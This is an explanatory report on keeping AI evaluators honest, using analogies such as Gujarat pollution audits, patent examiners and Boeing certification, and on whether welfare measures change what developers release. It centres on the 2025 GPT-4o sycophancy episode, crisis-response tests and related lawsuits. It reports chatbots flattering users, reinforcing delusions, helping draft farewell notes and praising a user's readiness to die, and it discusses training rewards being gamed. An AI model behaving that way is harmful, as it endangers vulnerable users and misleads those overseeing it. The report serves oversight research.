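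Testing whether jobs at AI companies influence evaluators' reports requires only better record-keeping. Evaluators could disclose every job, contract and offer from an AI company over the previous four years and the following two. Researchers could then compare the reports of people who later joined a developer with those of people who didn't. Because the field is so small, it may take years to gather enough cases to tell a pattern from chance.

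The messages between METR and the three dismissed researchers would show what the researchers shared, and OpenAI's written rules would show whether they were allowed to share it. OpenAI, METR and the researchers hold most of these records. A court or a congressional committee could demand them and read any genuine secrets in private.

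## What has kept inspectors honest in other industries

The strongest evidence on how to keep inspectors honest comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its own auditor, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and paid the auditor itself.

An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

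### The Gujarat trial

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new terms for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
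- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particulates, an air pollutant. Repeat readings showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new terms cut such false reports by about 80%.

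Pollution at the plants also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This estimate is also sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

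The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the pollution limit. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected about one plant in ten. Accurate audits would probably have changed much less if the regulator had ignored them.

The trial can't show which of the four changes caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all four. But several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting more honest people. Reported pollution also rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, though the trial didn't randomise the bonus, and something else may have changed at the same time.

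The changes probably also depend on one another. A plant could bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if no one repeated the auditor's readings, and repeat readings alone wouldn't stop auditors known for leniency from attracting customers.

### A lottery for Italian auditors

An Italian reform comes closer to testing random assignment alone. Mayors used to choose the auditors who oversaw their towns' budgets. In 2011 the national government replaced this with a lottery, which took effect in each town when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later.

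After the switch, towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. Towns collected more property tax, apparently by pursuing tax evaders, and did not cut spending. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%. The share reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%, so auditors had less reason to please the mayor. These results concern budgets, not the accuracy of audit reports, but they suggest that taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party helps even without bonuses or repeat checks.

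Both reforms were politically difficult. Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, preset fees and rechecking in 2012 but didn't put them into practice until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research. In Italy, large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee in 2019.

### Random assignment with few evaluators

A government could copy much of the Gujarat system for AI by assigning evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from a levy. Repeat checks would be harder to copy, because two honest teams of AI evaluators could reach different results. In Gujarat, the limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and checkers measured particulates with the same technology, so a large gap between their readings that always favoured the plant pointed to dishonesty. AI evaluators have no such agreed limit.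 Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators use different scoring rules and assumptions about attackers, and that developers sometimes update a model during a test.

A government could reduce this problem by giving the second team a frozen copy of the model and the first team's instructions. This would expose invented or selective results, though it wouldn't reveal flaws in the test itself.

Duflo and colleagues mention another way to check a monitor, which the economist David Rahman worked out in theory. Whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. In AI, a government might plant ten known weaknesses in test copies of a model. An evaluator who reported nine of them would deserve more trust than one who reported three, even if nobody agreed on how safe a model should be. But the developer would probably have to help plant the weaknesses,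 and could tip off an evaluator it wanted to keep.

The small number of evaluators is harder to overcome. Gujarat's trial began with 42 audit firms. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI in nonprofits and government institutes. Many of these organisations specialise, so a lottery might send experts on deceptive models to test a model's knowledge of viruses. This could reduce the lottery's benefits, since Vannutelli later found that Italian towns gained more from theirs when the auditors had more expertise. A lottery among evaluators qualified for each kind of test would help, but some tests may have only one or two qualified evaluators.

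### Jobs with the companies they inspected

Random assignment doesn't stop an inspector from hoping to work for the company later. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, looked for the effects of this hope in more than a million US patent applications. Many patent examiners leave for better-paid jobs at law firms that file patents for inventors. Examiners who left granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally grant 60 of a firm's 100 applications would grant about 68 to 71 for a future employer.

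Tabakovic and Wollmann tested several innocent explanations. The office distributes applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners couldn't pick the good ones from a favoured firm. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in their future employer's postal district, where they might have hoped to work. They were most generous in years when firms were hiring. Other inventors later cited the patents granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the office had approved weaker inventions.

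The prospect of an industry job may also encourage regulators to be strict. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More regulators moved to the private sector in the states and years with more enforcement, which is the opposite of what we would expect if banks gave jobs in return for leniency. Lucca and colleagues suggest that officials who have learned complicated rules become more valuable to banks. Regulators would then have a reason to be strict, but also to make the rules more complicated than necessary.

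This evidence is less direct than the patent data. Lucca and colleagues tracked movements between jobs rather than officials' decisions about future employers, so they could have missed individual favours. A bank under investigation may also need more compliance staff, regardless of how lenient or strict officials had been. *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), the three economists' summary of the research for Liberty Street Economics, cautions against treating it as conclusive.

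Investors seem to think former regulators are worth hiring. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* examined financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. The firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day they announced the hire. Investors may have expected favours from the agency or valued the new executive's expertise.

Bias and skill can also go together. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite studies in which credit analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies that later hired them. One of the studies, by Elisabeth Kempf, found that such analysts were still more accurate overall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the revolving door can be more desirable at some agencies than at others.

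AI evaluation shares features with both patent examination and bank supervision. A patent examiner's name appears on each decision, and busy supervisors approve most junior examiners' work without much scrutiny, so a law firm can easily see who has been generous. AI evaluators work in small teams, and only a few companies could offer them similar work, so those companies can also learn who was lenient. But AI developers want people who are good at breaking models, and an evaluator can show that skill by finding a serious flaw. The worst case would be a company that rewards evaluators for finding flaws and not reporting them.

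Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results don't by themselves justify restricting examiners' later jobs, which could discourage talented people from becoming examiners. Bank regulators already had trouble keeping staff. About 88% of employees who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Junior patent examiners' work rarely received a careful second review. In AI, reviewing each evaluator's findings this way would protect against some of the same bias without restricting where evaluators can work next.

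### Examiners stationed inside banks

Anthropic compares the METR employees in its offices to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Federal Reserve examiners worked inside the largest American banks before 2008, but they didn't prevent the risk-taking that led to the financial crisis. Afterwards, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to banks and employees who were afraid to speak up. This resembles the cultural capture that James Kwak described, and daily contact with a bank's managers may make it more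 likely.

Bank examiners have some important advantages over METR. A bank can't refuse to let them in or ask for a friendlier team, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR works at Anthropic by invitation and can't order the company to change anything. However, examiners' findings about a particular bank are normally confidential, whereas METR's contract lets it publish. If METR found a serious problem and Anthropic did nothing, METR could warn the public, but it would then depend on a government, customers or investors to act.

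The number of people also differs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

Rotation would be difficult at METR's size. Replacing a team of six every two years would take 24 people over eight years. Brundage and colleagues put METR's entire staff at roughly 21 to 50 in January 2026, and METR also works inside OpenAI. It could rotate one or two people at a time so that somebody always knew the company's systems, but the replacements would still come from the same small organisation.

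### Credit ratings paid for by the seller

Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into bonds and paid credit-rating agencies to judge how likely the bonds were to be repaid. If a top rating lowered the interest a bank had to pay on $1 billion of these bonds by half a percentage point, it would save the bank $5 million a year. The bank could therefore afford to pay a lenient agency more than a strict one, and strict agencies faced the same pressure to relax their standards that licensed private regulators of AI would face. When American house prices fell, many bonds with top ratings turned out to be far riskier than their buyers had believed.

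Wrong ratings alone don't prove bias, since honest analysts also underestimated how far house prices could fall. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the agencies' business interests influenced their ratings. The first compared two teams at one agency that judged the same kind of complex bond. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that assigned them, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore seems to have had better information than its published ratings reflected. The second study compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by bond sellers and an agency paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the seller-paid agency had more business at stake.

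Reforms to the credit rating industry still let sellers of securities choose and pay the agency that rated them. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for their work upfront, which made the fee less dependent on the final rating. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited the other services agencies could sell to companies they rated.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers still choose their evaluators. Strict credit rating agencies lost business because bond issuers could choose their raters in the same way. Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would therefore be more useful than only banning fees.

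Having buyers pay the inspector would work less well for AI than for bonds. Investors want an honest rating because they lose money if a bond isn't repaid. A business that buys an AI model wants to know whether the model will work, but the business would bear only a small part of the damage if the model helped someone start an epidemic. Most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer, so their governments are a more natural source of money for tests of catastrophic risks.

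### Boeing staff certifying the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to certify parts on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX this way. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

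In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know how much it had changed. This was a severe form of information capture, because Boeing supplied the FAA with much of the judgment as well as the facts.

The Boeing employees who certified parts were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In internal surveys, 39% of them reported undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who did object. The surveys can't show how many employees approved something they thought was unsafe, but a single dangerous part can bring down an aircraft.

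Regulators can sometimes delegate safely. Commercial flying in rich countries became exceptionally safe while the FAA delegated work to manufacturers' employees, though flying also had other protections, including test flights, mandatory accident reporting and publicly funded safety research. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept delegation but limited it for safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

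AI developers judge their own products even more, because most governments don't require anyone else to approve a model before its release. They are also under intense pressure to release models quickly. Whistleblower protection would be fairly easy to extend to AI, because it doesn't require agreed technical standards or more outside evaluators. California's SB 53 already provides some.

The limit on delegation is harder to copy. The FAA could take back responsibility for a flight-control system because it had the legal power to demand the designs and some engineers who could read them. A government that wanted to do the same with a model's safeguards would need similar power and expertise, and would also have to decide which parts of the model's development are safety-critical. Engineers know which aircraft systems can cause a crash, but AI researchers often discover only after training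 that a model has a dangerous ability.

### Inspecting company auditors after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after hiding large debts in its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had received about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting. If Andersen had refused to approve the accounts, it might have lost the consulting work as well as the audit. Andersen's consultants had also helped design some of the work that its auditors then had to judge.

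Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audited, and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that decides which auditors may audit public companies, inspects samples of the auditors' work and can fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but this proposal failed.

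Research suggests that the inspections improved audits. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared two groups of foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States: those the board could inspect, and those it couldn't because their countries, including China, didn't allow it. The auditors subject to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings reports after the inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

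These studies measure everyday audit quality, so they don't show how well inspections prevent another Enron. Brundage and colleagues note that inspectors have repeatedly found lax attention to detail and a tendency to tick boxes in audits. They also argue that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. The audited company still pays its auditor, and independent directors may not want a difficult auditor either.

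Auditors can also undermine inspections of their work. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired former employees of the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Its staff then revised some of their work before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. Gujarat's surprise visits would have failed in the same way if someone had told the auditors which plants would be visited.

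The proposed "auditor of auditors" in AI could work despite secrecy, because the oversight board's inspectors already read confidential files and publish only part of what they find. The limits on consulting would also be easy to apply to AI, and would stop an evaluator's owner from earning large sums by selling the developer's models.

A bigger difficulty is that the standards for evaluating AI are unsettled. Accountants had detailed auditing standards long before 2002, so the board's inspectors could compare an auditor's work with an established method. In AI, an inspector might penalise an evaluator for using an unfamiliar test that was better than the usual one. The inspector could begin with simpler questions, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it described, reported all the results and disclosed its conflicts of interest.

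The shortage of evaluators would also weaken the inspector's main threat, suspension. Suppose only three organisations can test the most capable models, and the inspector suspends one for dishonesty. Each of the other two would have to do 50% more work, or some models would go untested. The inspector might therefore hesitate to suspend anyone, and the evaluators would know this. Training more evaluators would make the threat more credible and give a lottery more names to draw from.

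## Whether user-welfare measures change what developers release

Accurate audits in Gujarat reduced pollution partly because the regulator could cut off a dirty plant's electricity. A user-welfare measure, which tracks whether a product helps or harms its users as distinct from how much they use it, also needs somebody to act on it. It can play three roles at an AI company:

- Published. The company or an outsider releases the result, and customers, journalists and regulators can respond to it.
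- Tracked. Staff follow the result inside the company, but managers may release a model however badly it scores.
- Blocking. The company holds back a model that scores below a set level.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why it had just withdrawn an update to ChatGPT. It said that the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and that it used its tests of misbehaviour such as deception more to track progress.

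### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this change and several others, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

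This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Suppose a reply's rating is the sum of its helpfulness and its flattery. The rating is a good guide to helpfulness if all replies flatter about equally. But training reinforces whatever raises the rating, so it will favor a reply with 5 points for helpfulness and 4 for flattery over one with 6 for helpfulness and 1 for flattery.

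The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares them with everyone else. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the article, which first appeared in The New York Times.

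Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The employees described a more specific warning than OpenAI did, but in both accounts, managers released the update because the user data looked good. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

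Users began complaining at once. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in a post about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it could miss dependence, because a person who comes to depend on a chatbot may stay satisfied for months. In a longer account in May, OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

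### How an average can hide harm

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, and an update raises the share with a harmful reply from 0.1% to 0.2%. The number of such conversations rises from 100,000 to 200,000 a day.

Average satisfaction may still rise. If users rate conversations out of 10, and the additional 100,000 harmful conversations each score 5 points lower while all the others score 0.1 higher, the average rises by about 0.095. The rise might be larger, because someone whose delusion the chatbot endorsed may give it the highest rating.

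An A/B test could detect the change if the company counted harmful replies. With 100,000 conversations on each version, it would expect about 100 harmful replies from the old version and 200 from the new, a difference far too large to be chance. With 5,000 on each, it would expect about 5 and 10, a difference that could easily be chance. A company that looked only at the average rating would approve the update with either sample size.

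### Growth targets and the return of GPT-4o

By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A spokesperson told them that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks return rates because people come back to a useful product. People often do return for that reason, but they may also return because they find a product hard to leave, and return rates alone don't show which reason applies.

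OpenAI had some evidence on how use relates to welfare from a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. It is still a reason not to treat more use as a sign of greater welfare.

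In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

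OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, citing low usage. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for subscribers. OpenAI (2026) says some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative ideation to other models.

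### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people showed signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. The last column below multiplies each rate by the 800 million weekly users the company then had.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
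| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users fall into more than one group, so the numbers can't simply be added. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people would have had these symptoms anyway.

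OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review them, and then searched real conversations for matches. Rare conditions are hard to count this way. Suppose 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so the apparent rate will be more than twice the true one. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms, but its post doesn't include the number.

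The company also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in real use. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations found that the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's automated tests showed the largest improvement. In difficult conversations about mental health, they rated 92% of the updated model's replies as acceptable, up from 27% for the August version of GPT-5, so the failure rate fell by almost 90%, from 73% to 8%. The clinicians' comparison used a different older model and other conversations, which may explain some of the gap between the two results. But OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to score it, and Goodhart's law predicts that a model will improve more on the score it is trained for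 than on an independent judge's ratings.

OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. It released the next model, GPT-5.1, in November 2025 even though the faster of its two versions did slightly worse on mental health than the October model, according to OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model). *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* notes a decline on emotional reliance too, though both results were still better than in August.

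A small decline may be acceptable in exchange for other improvements, and the model may have comfortably passed whatever minimum OpenAI required. Outsiders can't tell, partly because OpenAI revealed little about the tests. The programmer Simon Willison complained in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum* that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" beyond the names of broad categories. OpenAI did at least publish an unflattering result, but it still released the model.

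### Tests by outsiders

Transluce, one of the evaluators now working with OpenAI, published its own mental health evaluation in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 variants of models from eight developers. Automated judges scored 14 kinds of behaviour, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulated users more realistic.

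The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They almost never encouraged suicide, but many would still help with a practical task, such as writing a farewell note, when the details suggested that the user was in danger. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that models increasingly recommended support in the same reply that supplied harmful material.

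Other tests support the finding that models now handle obvious crises better than subtle ones. The benchmarking company mpathic reported in *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) that leading models mostly avoided harmful replies about suicide but did worse with eating disorders. The company works directly with leading AI developers, so it isn't entirely independent of them. It published the results in May 2026, eight months after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that scored best on suicide risk, so they could influence only later models.

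A third test examined ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had designed to be safer and launched in August 2026. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for children, compared it with the version teenagers had used before. Its researchers wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the old version gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases and the new one in 23%. The harsh verdict is more notable because the OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute that ran the test.

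The researchers also wrote about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders from more than a dozen new teenage accounts, and none of the linked parents received an alert. OpenAI answered that alerts begin only three hours after a parent links an account. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that only some of the test accounts were within those three hours. Longer-running accounts produced four alerts.

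In statements to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed Transluce's report, and Google said that Gemini was continuing to improve. None of the three mentioned delaying or changing a model because of the report. After Common Sense Media's test, OpenAI did not announce that it was withdrawing the teen version. Outside measures may still influence how developers train their next models. Transluce found improvement, but OpenAI and others were working on the same problems for their own reasons during that time, so the improvement can't show how much outside testing contributed.

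Goodhart's law applies to outside tests as well. Transluce has published its simulated users, scoring rules and transcripts so that others can check its work, and a developer could train a model on this material. The model would then score well with those 157 simulated users and might do no better with new ones. An evaluator could avoid this by publishing its method but keeping some of the simulated users secret and replacing them regularly.

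### Complaints, lawsuits and laws

The timing of OpenAI's decisions gives some idea of what influenced them:

| Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|
| April 2025: withdrawal of the GPT-4o update | Public complaints from users |
| August 2025: less validating GPT-5 | The April failure, troubling emails from users and the MIT study |
| August 2025: return of GPT-4o | Protests by users |
| September 2025: plan to protect teenagers and people in crisis | A lawsuit over a teenager's death |
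| February 2026: retirement of GPT-4o | Low usage, with several lawsuits pending |

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, alleging that GPT-4o had coached their 16-year-old son Adam towards suicide. A week later, the company announced that it would send some conversations with distressed users to a more careful model and strengthen protections for teenagers, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported. OpenAI gave itself 120 days to make progress. The lawsuit probably sped up the announcement, but it can't have caused GPT-5's safer behaviour, because OpenAI had released that model before the Raines sued.

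Many more families have since gone to court. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports at least 18 related cases in one California proceeding by June 2026. Some plaintiffs allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement. Florida sued the company that month, and eight more states followed in October. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), the eight want courts to order changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties. These are still allegations, and OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT.

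Lawsuits usually come too late to affect the model that prompted them. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, sued OpenAI a year later over advice from GPT-4o. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026), OpenAI replied that this version was no longer available. But the parents also asked the court to pause ChatGPT Health, a newer service that gives advice based on users' medical records, so the lawsuit could still restrict a current product.

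Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, counts three states that have passed laws on how chatbots must respond to a crisis. The article also cites a test in which none of 29 mental health chatbots met the full standard for a crisis response. New York's law on companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, took effect in November 2025, and California's took effect in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law also lets people sue if a violation harms them and, from July 2027, requires companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

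The reports will disclose the number of referrals, which companies would otherwise keep to themselves, but this number will be a poor measure of welfare. Referrals could rise because a chatbot recognises more people in danger or because it upsets more people. An exchange would count as a referral even if the chatbot displayed a hotline number and then helped to write a suicide note. A better report would also give the share of conversations in which the chatbot supplied something harmful, based on a sample that outside clinicians had checked.

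### Does competition reward the safer chatbot?

If people leave a chatbot that treats them badly, developers have a commercial reason to look after their users even without outside pressure. The April withdrawal gives this argument some support, because users hated the flattery and OpenAI acted within three days, much faster than a regulator could have. Parents, schools and employers also choose chatbots, and they have reason to avoid one that is in the news for encouraging suicide.

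Companies' models differ in ways a careful customer could notice. In a study posted in April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London had a simulated user with growing delusions talk to five models for 116 turns. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 recognised the danger, while Grok 4.1 Fast praised the user's readiness to die. Luke Nicholls, who led the study, concluded that such failures come from companies' choices and aren't inherent in the technology. The study also shows that competition had not yet made every large developer fix these failures.

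People who complained about flattery in public may still reward it in private. Users in the A/B test preferred the sycophantic version and came back to it more often. Subscribers persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users built their own versions when it was later removed. These users may have had good reasons, such as a writing style that suited their work, but their loyalty still gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep a model that was worse for people in crisis.

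A company also has little commercial reason to protect its most vulnerable users, because there are so few of them. If every user with signs of psychosis or mania left ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose 0.07% of its weekly users. Turley's goal was to gain 5% more daily users, a change roughly 70 times as large. Competition can push companies to fix faults that annoy most people, such as obvious flattery, but it does much less to prevent harm to a few. Lawsuits give companies a stronger reason to prevent such harm, because a single death can cost millions of dollars even if everyone else likes the product.

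### Opening the release decisions

Outsiders can tell whether a welfare measure can block a release only if they see what happened when it conflicted with the usage figures. For every version that reached A/B testing, a developer could disclose the welfare and usage results, the minimum scores it had set beforehand, and whether it released, changed or dropped the version. The dropped versions are the most important to disclose. Suppose a company tested 40 updates, and 10 of them raised usage but lowered welfare. Releasing nine of those 10 would suggest that it measured welfare without acting on the results. If it dropped or repaired six, the measure would have influenced its decisions.

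Someone outside the company would also have to check the welfare results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, points out that independent evaluators must take the companies' few public reports at face value. Simulated users can only partly replace those reports. Jared Moore worked on an earlier study in which GPT-4o sympathised with someone who had lost a job and then named tall bridges in New York when asked to. He told Tech Policy Press, in *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*, that the study convinced him simulations weren't enough and researchers needed real conversations. He later led the work on *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a test built from real transcripts.

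Those conversations contain some of the most private things people write, so a developer shouldn't simply publish them. It could let clinicians bound by confidentiality read a random sample with the names removed, and publish how often they agreed with its automated detector. If the clinicians also scored samples from before and after each update, without knowing which was which, the public would learn whether the update had helped.

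The lawsuits may produce some of this evidence sooner. Plaintiffs can ask a court for the messages in which OpenAI's managers weighed HH's return rates against their testers' doubts, and for similar records for later releases. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, and the records from after that date would show whether it has ever done so.

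## Whether safety thresholds, outside tests and boards have held back AI models

OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour problems mainly protects people who use ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written their own safety framework for capabilities that could harm everyone else, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These published policies link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or pauses.

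### How a safety framework works

Suppose a framework's threshold is the ability to give a beginner real help with a known biological weapon. Staff test whether a new model has this ability. If it does, the framework requires safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and protection against its theft. Someone then decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, describes two assessments, one of a model's capabilities and one of its safeguards, both done by the company's own teams. Outside testers can repeat or challenge either assessment, but the Forum says they can't replace the company's internal processes. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' frontier AI safety policies share a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

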